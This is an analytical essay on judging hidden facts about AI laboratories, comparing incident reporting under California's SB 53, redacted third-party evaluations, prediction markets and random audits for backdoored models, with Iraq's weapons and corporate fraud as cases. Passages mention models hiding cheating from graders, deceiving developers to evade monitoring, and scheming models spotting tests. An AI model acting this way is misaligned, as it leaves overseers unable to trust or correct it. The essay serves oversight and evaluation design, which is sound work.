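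The test-environment incidents would have been hard to classify under California's SB 53. Nobody is known to have died or been injured, but the law also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, if this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. It exempts behaviour that a test was designed to bring out. OpenAI's models tried to hide their cheating from the graders during a test of hacking, and lawyers could argue about whether the law covers this.

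If either company did file a report, the public couldn't get it. Sidley, another law firm, says SB 53 exempts these reports from California's public records law. CalMatters (2025) says the state can share them with legislators and the governor, possibly after companies have removed what they describe as trade secrets. The law also has a confidential channel for large developers' assessments of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally, according to Counsel Stack. Confidential reports are useful to the officials who read them, but they give everyone else no more information than silence would.

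The main exception is a yearly summary. Fisher Phillips says that by January 1, 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must begin publishing anonymised incident reports, and the attorney general must begin publishing summaries of whistleblower reports. If five out of ten companies subject to the law had reported incidents, a forecaster would have a rough base rate but would not learn which five they were.

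California's reporting deadline also starts only when a company discovers an incident. A company that reviews few transcripts discovers few incidents and has few deadlines to meet, so its legal record can look better than a more careful competitor's. The law does require companies to publish a report before releasing a new frontier model, including the results of risk assessments and whether outside evaluators took part (Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI*). This makes it easier to tell which companies used outside evaluators, but not how thorough the evaluations were.

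### The examples Anthropic left out

In August 2026, Anthropic argued in its *Risk Report* that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), who reviewed a fuller internal version for METR, agreed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough. They called the report far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment.

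The internal version of the report contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public. These led the reviewers to believe that the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who reasoned perfectly from the published version alone would have been too confident in the monitoring.

Anthropic may have made the redactions for safety rather than to make itself look better, since a description of something the monitors missed can help people or models evade them. But whatever its motives, a laboratory with that policy will tend to withhold evidence of weakness more often than evidence of strength, and readers should allow for that.

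Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report, so they could not search the company's records for worse examples. Anthropic also had the right to veto their review or redact any part of it. It made no redactions, and they say they did not change any conclusions while Anthropic checked their work. Publication of a critical review under these terms is good evidence that the company doesn't suppress all criticism, but readers would not know about any reviews it had blocked.

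### Evaluators inside the laboratory

On October 15, Anthropic announced a closer arrangement with METR. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that six people from METR received nearly the same access to internal tools and systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment team, along with company computers and a place to work. Anthropic cannot veto publication of their risk analysis, but it can require redactions.

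OpenAI followed in mid-November, when it announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

Unlike outside reviewers, these evaluators can look for evidence that nobody has selected for them. The fourth Claude incident suggests that even the prospect of such scrutiny can help, since Anthropic found the incident only because it was preparing material for METR. A delay matters less than a redaction to someone who can wait for the truth, but it can turn a correct "yes" into a "no" on a question with a deadline.

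METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) shows how redaction can work under such terms. METR had extensive private data for the review. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, but METR had the right to say whether Anthropic had done so and whether any findings depended significantly on the redacted material. METR says its report describes all the redactions that were important to its conclusions. It agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

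METR had made similar statements in earlier work. In the spring, its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, said that no redacted information was important to its conclusions except where noted. Its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), from March, summarized what Anthropic had removed from the public version.

### What a redaction does to a clean report

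The right to disclose a redaction can matter as much as the right to avoid one. In the opening example, the chance of a serious failure is 20%. Suppose evaluators would find a failure 80% of the time when there is one and never raise a false alarm, and the laboratory would remove half of the failures they found from their reports. Suppose also that 10% of reports with no failure in them have important redactions for innocent reasons, such as protecting a trade secret.

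| Terms of publication | What the reader sees | Chance of a serious failure |
|---|---|---|
| The laboratory can remove findings without saying so | No failure reported | 13% |
| The laboratory cannot remove findings | No failure reported | 4.8% |
| Evaluators must declare important redactions | No failure reported, none declared | 4.8% |
| Evaluators must declare important redactions | No failure reported, at least one declared | 51% |

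If the laboratory can redact a report without the public knowing, the public learns no more from a team that finds four out of five failures than it did from the laboratory's silence alone. If the team can disclose that redactions were made, a report with none is as reassuring as one the laboratory could not edit, and a report with one becomes a serious warning. A laboratory with nothing to hide would then have a reason to redact as little as possible, as in the unravelling argument.

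The 51% depends heavily on how common innocent redactions are. If half of all clean reports contained them, a declared redaction would imply only a 20% chance of a failure, the same as before anyone read the report. So METR's statements about whether redacted information affected its conclusions are more useful than a count of redactions. It would be even more useful if evaluators could say in which direction the missing evidence would shift their conclusions, as Jurkovic and colleagues did about monitoring.

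All of this relies on the evaluators' honesty and independence. Evaluators know that a company that cannot veto their report may still decide whether to invite them back. Readers can't check a redaction statement themselves, but a misleading one would be riskier if several evaluators had separate access. OpenAI's four agreements might eventually provide that check.

Cotra (2026) raises a deeper objection to trusting conclusions whose evidence is private. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* argues that safety standards cannot develop if people have to rely on opaque judgment. There are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control, and outsiders can hardly improve the methods without seeing the evidence. The table's assumption that evaluators would find 80% of serious failures treats this problem as mostly solved. If they would find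 only 20%, even an unredacted clean report would lower the chance of a serious failure from 20% to just 17%.

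## How have crowds, experts and inspectors done on the same hidden fact?

A fair comparison would put the same question about an AI system to a market, outside experts and auditors, and then reveal the answer. No such case seems to exist. Anthropic's statement about its training compute made it possible to check outside experts' estimates, but no market or auditor had judged the same figures. Markets on whether published experiments will replicate pair a crowd's forecast with a direct check, but usually nobody is hiding the answer. The best-documented case with all three methods is the search for banned weapons in Iraq. Corporate fraud and the origin of Covid-19 cover some of what the Iraq case leaves out.

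### The estimate of October 2002

After the Gulf War of 1991, the United Nations required Iraq to give up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes. In October 2002, with another war approaching, the American intelligence agencies gave their joint view in *Iraq's Continuing Programs for Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2002). They had high confidence that Iraq possessed chemical and biological weapons, and thought it probably had 100 to 500 metric tons of chemical agents. They had only moderate confidence that Iraq had no nuclear weapon yet but would probably have one by 2007 to 2009.

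In the estimate, the agencies also admitted that they lacked specific information on many important parts of these programmes, and blamed Iraq's skill at hiding them. They judged with high confidence that they were failing to detect portions of the weapons programmes, which made missing evidence part of the case for the weapons.

The State Department's intelligence bureau dissented, seeing no compelling case that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. Most agencies thought some aluminium tubes that Iraq was trying to buy were for centrifuges that enrich uranium, but the bureau thought they were for artillery rockets. Experts at the Department of Energy agreed about the tubes but still believed the nuclear programme had restarted. An Air Force official doubted that Iraq's drones were mainly for spreading chemical or biological agents. But none of the dissents in the summary challenged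 the claim that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, so giving the dissenters more weight would have improved the nuclear judgment without correcting that claim.

The agencies stated "high confidence" rather than a probability, so we can't calculate their Brier score. If "high confidence" meant 90%, they would have scored 0.81 on the chemical and biological weapons, more than three times the 0.25 penalty for answering 50%.

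### Betting on a discovery

TradeSports offered contracts that would pay if someone found weapons of mass destruction in Iraq by the end of May, June, July or September 2003. At times the price implied a probability above 80%, according to *Information (In)Efficiency in Prediction Markets* (Snowberg, Wolfers and Zitzewitz, 2005).

These were disclosure questions, so a low price would have been weak evidence about whether the weapons existed. But nobody can find weapons that do not exist, so if we ignore false reports, traders who gave a discovery more than an 80% chance must have thought it at least that likely that Iraq had the weapons. The market was therefore wrong about whether the weapons existed, as well as about whether they would be found.

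The price fell as American troops searched and found nothing. CNN/Money (2003) reported that the September contract implied a 21% chance on July 30, 2003. Bailey (2003) reported the same day in *Betting On Terror* that the July contract was selling for $5 out of a possible $100, down from a high of $29. He suggested the low price might reflect on the quality of traditional intelligence.

But the traders may still have believed that the weapons existed. Suppose they began with a 90% probability that the weapons existed and thought that, if so, searchers had an 80% chance of finding them by the end of July. Finding nothing by then would lower the probability that they existed only to 64%. If the traders also thought that two more months of searching had a one in three chance of finding weapons missed so far, the September contract would be worth 0.64 × ⅓, or 21%. The same price would fit traders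 who thought the weapons had only a 25% chance of existing but would almost certainly be found by September if they did.

The $5 price for July is also suspicious because the contract had only about two days left. If a discovery had a 5% chance every two days, the chance of at least one by the end of September would have been about 80%, nearly four times what the September contract implied. Such contracts can stay too expensive partly because betting against them ties up a lot of money for a small gain. A reader quoted in Midas Oracle's *Irak WMDs prediction markets* raised that possibility about the Iraqi contracts.

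### Inspectors with months of work left

UN inspectors returned to Iraq on November 27, 2002, after four years away. By the end of February they had carried out more than 550 inspections at about 350 sites, with 84 inspectors in the country, according to United Nations (2003). They arrived without notice, nearly always got in promptly, and saw no convincing evidence that Iraq had known they were coming. A separate team from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) made 218 nuclear inspections at 141 sites.

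On March 7, 2003, the heads of both teams reported to the UN Security Council. Mohamed ElBaradei of the IAEA said that his inspectors had found no evidence or plausible sign of a revived nuclear programme, and no indication that Iraq had tried to import the tubes for centrifuges. Blix (2003), in *Oral introduction of the 12th quarterly report of UNMOVIC*, was more guarded about the search for chemical and biological weapons. His teams looked for mobile laboratories and found vehicles for testing food. They also used ground-penetrating radar at several places and found no underground factories or stores.

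The inspectors did find some violations. They had discovered empty chemical munitions in January, and they were supervising the destruction of a missile, the Al Samoud 2, that could fly further than the UN allowed. When inspectors can find small violations, their failure to find large ones is more reassuring, although a missile that Iraq had declared was much easier to find than a hidden stock of nerve agent.

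Blix did not declare Iraq free of banned weapons. He said that checking the remaining issues would take months, even with Iraqi help. His staff had asked 38 people for private interviews, but only ten had accepted on the inspectors' terms, seven of them in the previous week. He also said he would rather have twice as much good information about where to look than twice as many inspectors. He recalled in his *Notes for briefing the Security Council on UNMOVIC's Readiness to Resume Operations* (2003) that the UN withdrew his staff on March 18, the day before the war began.

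The inspectors' failure to find weapons by March should have lowered confidence in the October estimate, though an incomplete inspection could not have refuted it. If the inspectors had a 30% chance of finding a real stockpile by then, someone who began 90% sure that the weapons existed should have dropped to 86%, and someone who began at 50% should have dropped to 41%. If the inspectors' chance was 70%, those beliefs should have dropped to 73% and 23%. A few more months of finding nothing should have lowered confidence further.

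### What the search after the war found

The United States created the Iraq Survey Group in May 2003 to settle whether Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. Charles Duelfer, who led the investigation from January 2004, writes in *The Iraq Survey Group and the Search for WMD* that the group had about 1,600 personnel, including support staff, and began with a list of more than 500 suspicious sites. He recalls that visits to the sites didn't produce the expected discoveries. The group then relied more on interviews with hundreds of Iraqis, including Saddam Hussein, and on thousands of boxes of captured documents.

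By September 2004, the Iraq Survey Group had concluded that Iraq secretly destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991, and it had found no credible signs of later production. Its key findings, which begin with *Regime Strategic Intent*, also state that Saddam ended the nuclear programme in 1991 and that Iraq appeared to have destroyed its biological weapons in 1991 and 1992.

Even an occupying army could not prove that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction. The group lacked the evidence to document the destruction of every biological weapon, and fragments of up to 25 bombs might remain undiscovered. Iraq had too many conventional munitions for anyone to examine them all. Searchers also found a few old, abandoned chemical munitions, which could have caused an argument about a loosely worded contract.

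| Who judged | When | Conclusion | How it compares with the final findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| US intelligence agencies | October 2002 | Iraq has chemical and biological weapons | Wrong, with high confidence |
| UN inspectors | March 2003 | No evidence found so far, and months of work remaining | Correct, but not a verdict |
| TradeSports traders | At the highest price | More than 80% chance of a discovery | Badly wrong |
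| TradeSports traders | July 30, 2003 | 21% chance of a discovery by September | On the right side, after months of failed searching |

The inspectors did best, but they had the easiest task, because they only had to report what they had found and nobody asked them for a probability. Blix's report was compatible with either a 20% or a 70% chance of hidden weapons, so it would have been useful to know his private estimate.

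### How the experts went wrong

A commission appointed by the US president examined the agencies' work on Iraq in a chapter titled *Case Study*. It concluded that nearly all their main judgments were wrong, except the one about long-range missiles.

The agencies had made the opposite mistake before. In November 1990 they thought Iraq was unlikely to have a nuclear weapon until the late 1990s. After the Gulf War they learned that its programme was much more advanced than anyone had expected. The commission thought analysts were reasonable to suspect afterwards that Iraq was still hiding weapons. But the suspicion became a presumption, and analysts began to require proof that the weapons did *not* exist.

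The aluminium tubes, for example, had the same dimensions and material as tubes in rockets that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996. Iraq said the new tubes were for rockets too. Analysts who believed Iraq had a nuclear programme called that a cover story. They were right that Iraq's denial meant little, but the matching dimensions were much better evidence that the tubes were for rockets, since the match would have been a strange coincidence if the tubes were meant for centrifuges.

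Analysts also had fewer independent sources than it seemed. Almost all their information about Iraq's supposed mobile biological laboratories came from one informant, code-named Curveball, who had made it up. Repeated briefings could give the president the impression that new evidence was confirming the old when it all came from the same source. Serious doubts about Curveball emerged within the intelligence agencies before Secretary of State Colin Powell presented the case to the UN, but nobody told him.

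The commission found no evidence that political pressure had changed the assessments. It blamed analysts for not telling policymakers how little evidence they had, but not for missing a secret that only a handful of Saddam's advisers fully knew.

### Why the market did no better

Snowberg and colleagues give two reasons for the high price. New information about the weapons was expensive to get, and it was hard to bet against the White House's case because the weapons could still exist somewhere even if they were absent from almost everywhere. Finding them at a single site would have settled the question immediately.

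In a later paper, the same economists went further and said that these markets had no information to combine, because people in Iraq who might have known something were probably not trading. Robin Hanson, the economist behind a Pentagon plan for markets on Middle Eastern politics, disagreed in Overcoming Bias' *Prediction Markets “Fail” To Mooch*. He argued that the information existed but that the market offered traders too little reward for finding it. Traders look for information until finding more would cost them more than they could win, so an organiser who wants better information can subsidise trading to raise the reward. Hanson also thought that traders had many clues that were easy to find, and that much of the trading was probably based on them.

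Hanson is right that some information was available, since the inspectors' reports of March 2003 were free to read. He is also right that the reward was small. TradeSports typically handled hundreds of thousands of dollars on one event, so an adviser to Saddam who knew the truth would have risked his life to win perhaps that much.

It is less clear that a larger reward would have revealed the truth, because many well-placed Iraqis were wrong too. According to a New York Times article quoted by Midas Oracle, even Saddam's senior commanders believed Iraq had the weapons until about three months before the war, when he shocked them by admitting that there were none. Until then, a subsidy that persuaded Iraqi generals to trade might have pushed the price further in the wrong direction. After the war, tips about hidden weapons almost never proved useful, and Duelfer says many were scams by people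 hoping for a reward.

Hanson could reply that a liar in a market has to risk money, whereas someone who sells a false tip does not. That is an advantage, but the organiser would still have to decide how much to spend on the subsidy. A comment below Hanson's post points out that a market with too small a subsidy can seem to work properly while giving poor predictions. The organiser could not have told from the price that an adviser with better information had stayed away.

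### How far Iraq resembles an AI laboratory

Intelligence analysts had spies and satellites as well as public evidence, so they are not quite outside experts in the sense used here. Their failure shows that more evidence can make experts more confident without making them more accurate, especially if it comes from someone who is hiding something or lying. Someone judging a laboratory from public documents has fewer sources that could mislead them, but also fewer ways to check those sources.

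The most immediate danger for AI auditors is reasoning the way analysts did about the tubes. An auditor who suspects a model of scheming may read bad behaviour as proof and good behaviour as a sign that the model recognised the test. Either reading can be correct, but the audit is pointless if every possible result supports the suspicion. Auditors can guard against this by writing down beforehand how likely each result would be from a sound model and from a flawed one.

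Saddam also had a reason to bluff. PBS (2004) reports that he wanted the world to believe he had more weapons than he did, partly because he and his advisers thought such weapons had helped Iraq in its war with Iran. A laboratory has little reason to pretend that a thief has copied its weights or that its model has a backdoor. It might exaggerate the strength of an unreleased model, though, so the Iraqi case is a closer match for that question.

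Physical inspection differs even more from auditing an AI model. Inspectors in Iraq had to search a large country where weapons could be moved, while a model's weights are a file that auditors can copy and test repeatedly. Auditors can examine the whole file and still not understand it, so their difficulty is recognising what is there rather than finding where to look. The inspectors in Iraq also had the authority of the Security Council and the threat of war behind them, which Blix thought might explain Iraq's prompt cooperation. Most AI evaluators instead get access by invitation.

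Iraq destroyed weapons in secret and then could not convince inspectors that it had destroyed them all. A laboratory that deletes its logs could have similar trouble proving that nothing was stolen.

### Who uncovers corporate fraud

Iraq is a single case, so it cannot show how often each method works. Corporate fraud provides hundreds of cases in which a company hid something and the truth came out.

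In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales (2010) identified who brought to light each of 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees revealed 17% of them, journalists 13%, industry regulators 13%, auditors 10%, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, 7%.

Money seems to help explain who exposes fraud. Under American law, a person who exposes fraud against the government can receive a share of the money it recovers. This matters most in health care, where the government pays many of the bills. Employees exposed 41% of health care frauds, compared with 14% in other industries. This supports Hanson's view that people supply more information when someone pays them properly, although these employees had to produce evidence that would stand up in court.

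The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners studies a different problem, mostly employees stealing from or cheating their own organisations. In its 2024 *Report to the Nations*, tips uncovered 43% of the frauds and external audits uncovered 3%. More than half of the tips came from employees.

These percentages are shares of the frauds that somebody caught, not detection rates. If employees reported most frauds in the winter, the auditors' share would look small even if auditors would have noticed half of all frauds in the spring. Audits may also deter fraud, and the percentages don't count frauds that were prevented. An ordinary financial audit checks whether a company's accounts are broadly right, so it may miss a theft too small to affect them.

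### Estimating the frauds nobody found

*How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) uses the collapse of Arthur Andersen to estimate how many frauds go undetected. Andersen was one of the world's five largest accounting firms until it collapsed in 2002, after the scandal at its client Enron. Its other clients needed new auditors, and investors, journalists and regulators looked at them more closely. Having hired Andersen therefore made a company that was hiding a fraud more likely to be caught.

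The calculation starts from a simple relationship:

P(caught) = P(fraud) × P(caught, given fraud)

Outsiders can observe only the left side. But suppose that Andersen's former clients were no more dishonest than other companies, and that the extra scrutiny exposed every fraud among them. The share of them caught then equals P(fraud), and dividing the share caught at other companies by it gives the normal detection rate:

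Normal detection rate = share caught at other companies / share caught at Andersen's former clients

For example, if investigators caught 3% of other companies and 9% of Andersen's former clients, the normal detection rate would be one third. Dyck and his colleagues arrived at a rate of about one third, and from that they estimated that about 10% of large public companies were committing securities fraud in an average year, with a 95% confidence interval from 7% to 14%.

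If the first assumption is wrong, the estimated detection rate could be too low. For example, if Andersen's clients had been 50% more likely to commit fraud than other companies, the 9% in the example would imply a fraud rate of only 6% elsewhere, and catching 3% would mean a detection rate of one half. The researchers compared the two groups before the collapse and did not find that Andersen's clients were unusually fraudulent. If the second assumption is wrong and even the extra scrutiny missed some frauds, the normal detection rate is below one third, which is why the researchers call their estimate of undetected fraud a lower bound.

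Forecasters lack this detection rate for stolen weights and unreported failures. With it, they could estimate the total number of cases from the number known, just as they can use *d* to convert the price of a disclosure question into a probability. But the method needs hundreds of companies, some of which come under sudden extra scrutiny for reasons unrelated to their own conduct. There are only a few leading AI laboratories. If a prominent evaluator closed and three laboratories had to find a new one, a single extra discovery could greatly change the estimated rate.

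The fraud figures may also overstate how useful tips would be for AI. An accountant can recognise a false invoice, but an outsider could plant a backdoor without anyone at the laboratory knowing. Tips are better suited to exposing failures that staff saw and managers kept quiet.

### Broad agreement about Covid-19

Sometimes different groups reach nearly the same answer and nobody can check it. For example, the virus that causes Covid-19 very likely either passed to humans naturally from an animal or escaped through a research-related accident. This happened in 2019 or earlier, so the answer is fixed, but no decisive evidence has become public.

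In early 2024, two groups published probabilities for how COVID-19 began. Good Judgment, a forecasting company, asked more than 50 "superforecasters", people with outstanding records on earlier questions, to discuss the question for several weeks. Together they gave a natural origin a 74% chance and a research accident 25%. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute surveyed 168 experts in virology, epidemiology and related fields for *The Origin and Implications of the COVID-19 Pandemic*. On average, they gave a natural origin a 77% chance. About a fifth of them thought an accident or another unnatural origin was at least as likely as a natural one.

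The small difference of three percentage points does little to confirm either group's estimate, because both groups had read largely the same papers and lacked the same laboratory records. If Chinese officials withheld something important, neither group saw it. Reciprocal scoring would have given both groups good scores whatever the true origin. Scoring against the true origin would give the superforecasters a Brier score of about 0.07 if the origin was natural and 0.55 if it was not.

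Intelligence agencies have not settled the question either. In January 2025 the CIA said that it considered a research-related origin more likely, but with low confidence. An on-site inspection was also inconclusive. A team assembled by the World Health Organization (WHO) visited Wuhan in early 2021 and, together with Chinese scientists, called a laboratory accident extremely unlikely. The WHO's director-general then said that the team had had trouble getting raw data and that the possibility of a laboratory accident needed further investigation.

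Evidence about the first Covid-19 infections may have disappeared within weeks. Evidence about an AI system can last longer, because the suspect model may still exist years later for auditors to test. Questions about theft are more like the Covid-19 question, because the logs may be gone.

### The methods side by side

These cases suggest the following comparison. Tips from insiders have their own row because they exposed more of the corporate frauds than auditors did.

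| Method | Main evidence | Incentive to be right | Typical error | Cost | Does it need the concealer's cooperation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd or market | Public reports, and occasionally an insider's trades | Money or reputation, if the question settles | Repeating a mistake that everyone has read | Low, unless the organiser has to pay for rare information | No, but the concealer influences what the crowd reads |
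| Outside experts | Public evidence and technical knowledge | Mostly reputation, and weak if the truth never appears | Sharing an assumption and treating contrary evidence as concealment | Low to moderate | No, but missing records leave them guessing |
| Audit or inspection | The model, the site or the records | Professional duty, sometimes weakened by the wish for another contract | Missing what is well hidden, or stopping too early | High, and enormous in Iraq | Usually, unless a law or a court compels access |
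| Insiders' tips | What people saw at work | Conscience or a reward, against the fear of losing a job | Silence, and false tips when rewards are easy to claim | Low for the public, often high for the insider | No, but the concealer can threaten or mislead the insider |

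## How can forecasts and audits be combined?

Suppose an organiser wants to know which of 200 models have backdoors but can afford to audit only ten. The organiser could run a random audit by collecting forecasters' probabilities for every model, then choosing ten models at random, auditing them and paying forecasters for their accuracy on those ten. Nobody has to wait for a confession, and forecasters gain nothing by agreeing with one another, as they can under peer-based scoring. They also have a reason to think about all 200 models, because any of them could be audited.

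Hanson (1990), in *Could Gambling Save Science*, described a similar scheme, which he called an audit lottery, citing a textbook on law and economics. He wanted people to bet on scientific disputes, but a small market might not be able to pay an expert judge. In his example, bettors have staked only $10. The judge charges $5, and the fee can be at most 10% of the stakes, so the market needs $50. It therefore gambles the $10 at fair odds for a one-in-five chance of $50. If it wins, every bet is worth five times as much and the judge decides who was right. If it loses, the bets are worthless and no judge is needed. On average, the bets keep their value and judging costs only $1.

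### Why honesty still pays

Suppose the organiser of the random audit pays each forecaster $20 × (1 − Brier score) for every audited model. A forecaster who thinks a model has a 30% chance of a backdoor expects $15.80 if the model is audited and she said 30%, but only $15.00 if she said 10% or 50%. The model has a 5% chance of being audited, so before the draw she expects 79 cents for saying 30% and 75 cents for saying 10% or 50%. Saying 30% still pays best because the 5% chance scales every expected payment equally. Lehmann notes that this holds for any chance of a check above zero, as long as forecasters are indifferent to risk.

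The $20 is a $1 payment divided by the 5% chance of an audit. With this scaling, each forecast is worth as much on average as if the organiser audited all 200 models and paid up to $1 for each. Nobody can earn more than $200 under either plan. Without the scaling, honesty would still pay best, but the advantage of saying 30% over saying 10% would shrink from 4 cents to 0.2 cents. Few people would do any research for that. (Even 4 cents is not much, so an organiser who wanted serious work would have to raise all the amounts.)

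Paying forecasters for accuracy also works better than offering one prize for the best score. If ten of the 200 models have backdoors, a random draw of ten models has a 59% chance of including none of them. In that case, someone who lazily answered 0% for every model would get a perfect score and beat a rival who honestly answered 5%. The forecaster who answered 0% has a slightly worse Brier score on average (0.05 against 0.0475) but would still win the prize more than half the time.

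Hanson thought the main limit on audit lotteries was people's dislike of risk. If an organiser audited one model in a million and paid a million times as much, most forecasters would ignore the offer.

### Which experiments will replicate?

Social scientists have tried something similar on their own published findings. They replicate a finding by repeating the study with new data, and usually count the replication as a success if the effect is statistically significant and in the same direction as before. Replication, like an audit, is slow and expensive, so organisers of several replication projects asked other researchers to predict the results.

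*Predicting replicability* (Gordon, Viganola and colleagues, 2021) pooled four such projects covering 103 findings. Participants first answered a survey, then traded contracts for ten days or two weeks, using tokens that the organisers later exchanged for money. Market prices were on the right side of 50% for 73% of the findings. The correlation with the results was 0.58 for prices and 0.56 for survey averages, so trading added little to the survey.

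Replication Index's *Predicting Replication Outcomes* (2021) breaks down the markets' record by prediction. Of the 31 findings the markets predicted would fail to replicate, 28 did fail, but only 47 of the 72 they predicted would replicate did so. If we treat a prediction of failure as an alarm, the markets had a detection rate of 53% (28 of 53 failures) and a false alarm rate of 6% (3 of 50 successes). That is a useful record for such a cheap method, although presumably few of the original researchers were trying to fool forecasters.

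The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) paid for a larger trial called SCORE. According to Liu, Gordon and colleagues' *Replication Markets* (2020), forecasters were to judge claims from about 3,000 papers, of which replication teams would check only about 250. One forecasting team, Replication Markets, used surveys and markets. The other, repliCATS, had small groups discuss each claim before giving final answers. According to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026), researchers tried to replicate 164 papers and succeeded with 49% of them.

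SCORE also included a separate set of 100 claims from early papers about the Covid-19 pandemic, with 29 usable replications. *Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science claims in COVID-19 preprints* (2025) compares several methods for predicting whether these claims would replicate.

| Findings | Forecasting method | Correct | Correct if someone always gave the commoner answer |
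|---|---|---|---|
| 103 pooled findings | Markets | 73% | 51% |
| Main SCORE papers | Replication Markets | 78% | About 51% |
| Main SCORE papers | repliCATS | 76% | About 51% |
| 29 Covid-19 claims | Final market prices | 69% | 66% |
| 29 Covid-19 claims | Survey averages | 72% | 66% |
| 29 Covid-19 claims | Starting prices, set by a simple statistical rule | 76% | 66% |

The main SCORE figures are for each team's best-performing measure, so they overstate performance a little. The Covid-19 results are much less impressive. The final prices predicted 20 of the 29 claims correctly, only one more than predicting that every claim would replicate. The starting prices, which were based on the strength of the original statistical evidence, predicted 22 correctly. A difference of two claims could easily be luck, but it gives no sign that the traders improved on the starting prices. A trial on AI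 models should include a similar baseline, such as the results of a backdoor scanner that takes little compute.

SCORE's selection was not entirely random either. Researchers drew papers at random, then replicated those for which they had the resources and a willing specialist. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) reports that teams completed replications of 16% of the eligible psychology papers and 8% of those in education. A forecaster who anticipated this difference could have put more effort into the psychology papers, a danger that Liu and colleagues recognised.

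The true answers also arrived about a year late. To keep people interested, Replication Markets awarded monthly survey prizes based on surrogate scores, which estimate a person's accuracy from everyone's answers. Liu and colleagues saw participation rise afterwards. On the Covid-19 claims, the combined forecasts of the five people with the best surrogate scores were right for 22 of 29 claims, compared with 21 for the whole survey. Paying early therefore did no visible harm, but one more correct forecast is very weak evidence that the scores identified the best forecasters.

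### Sending auditors to the likeliest cases

If backdoors are rare, auditors who pick models at random spend most of their effort on models without one. Auditing ten of the 200 models at random would find half a backdoor on average. Suppose well-calibrated forecasters give 20 models a 30% chance of having a backdoor and the other 180 about a 2% chance, so that six of the ten backdoors are in the first group and four are in the second. Auditing ten models from the first group would find three backdoors on average, six times as many as auditing at random.

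But those audits would be a misleading sample, because three in ten of the audited models would have backdoors, compared with one in twenty overall. Nobody would test the models with low forecasts, so if the crowd had missed a whole class of backdoors, it could keep missing them and still have a good record.

Targeting audits also gives forecasters a reason to hold back what they know. Suppose a market puts the chance that a model has a backdoor at 30%, and a trader knows the model is clean. She would normally bet against a backdoor until the price fell. But if auditors examine only the highest-priced models, a lower price takes this one off their list, and her bets never pay. She does better to bet only a little, so that the price stays high enough for the model to be audited.

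Liu and colleagues describe a fix called a decision market. The organiser gives every model some chance of being audited, announces how that chance will depend on the forecasts, and divides each payment by that chance. For example, the organiser could draw eight models from the group of 20 and two from the group of 180. The chances would be 40% and about 1.1%, so the organiser would multiply payments by 2.5 in the first group and by 90 in the second. The trader no longer loses by pushing the price down, because the payment rises to offset her lower chance of being paid.

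| Audits of the 20 high-rated models | Audits of the 180 low-rated models | Backdoors found on average | Multiplier for each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (typical random draw) | 9 | 0.5 | 20 and 20 |
| 5 | 5 | 1.6 | 4 and 36 |
| 8 | 2 | 2.4 | 2.5 and 90 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.0 | 2 and none |

The same multipliers correct the estimate of the total number of backdoors. With eight audits in the high-rated group and two in the low-rated group, auditors find an average of 2.4 backdoors in the first and 0.044 in the second. The multipliers scale these averages to 6 and 4, which add up to the true total of 10. A single trial could still be far off. About 96% of the time, the auditors would find no backdoors in the low-rated group and estimate that it has none. In nearly all the remaining cases, they would find one and estimate 90. The five-and-five plan finds fewer backdoors but gives steadier estimates.

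*Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market* (Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues, 2024) used forecasts to choose which studies to replicate, and 54% of the chosen studies replicated successfully. The 162 social scientists who took part traded on whether 41 studies would replicate, knowing that the 12 with the highest prices, the 12 with the lowest and two random others would be checked. Each of the 17 studies in between had about a 12% chance of being chosen. An estimate of the success rate for all 41 would have to count each of the two random studies 8.5 times, so those two results would make up 41% of the estimate.

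Someone looking for backdoors has less reason to thoroughly check the models the crowd rates least likely to have them, but thoroughly checking a few of these models is the only protection against a crowd that is confidently wrong.

### When the auditor makes mistakes

So far we have assumed that the auditors are always right. If they miss a quarter of backdoors and never raise a false alarm, a forecaster who thinks a model has a 40% chance of having a backdoor should say 30%, the chance that the auditors will report one. She is now predicting what the auditors will report, much as a trader on a disclosure question predicts the announcement.

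Replications have this problem too. The replication rate for SCORE's papers ranged from 29% to 75% across thirteen ways of judging success, and a forecaster who wants to be paid has to predict the result under whichever one the organiser uses.

If the organiser knows the auditors' error rates, a surrogate score can correct for them. Let *m* be the share of backdoors the auditors miss, and assume no false alarms. (Liu and colleagues' full formula allows for both kinds of error.)

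Score after an alarm = (Brier score if there is a backdoor − *m* × Brier score if there is none) / (1 − *m*)

Score after a clean result = Brier score if there is none

With *m* at 25%, a forecaster who says 80% scores (0.04 − 0.25 × 0.64) / 0.75, or −0.16, after an alarm and 0.64 after a clean result. If the model has a backdoor, her average score is 0.75 × (−0.16) + 0.25 × 0.64 = 0.04, the same as with a perfect audit. The unusually good score after an alarm makes up for the bad score when the audit misses the backdoor. A forecaster who believes 40% again does best by saying 40%.

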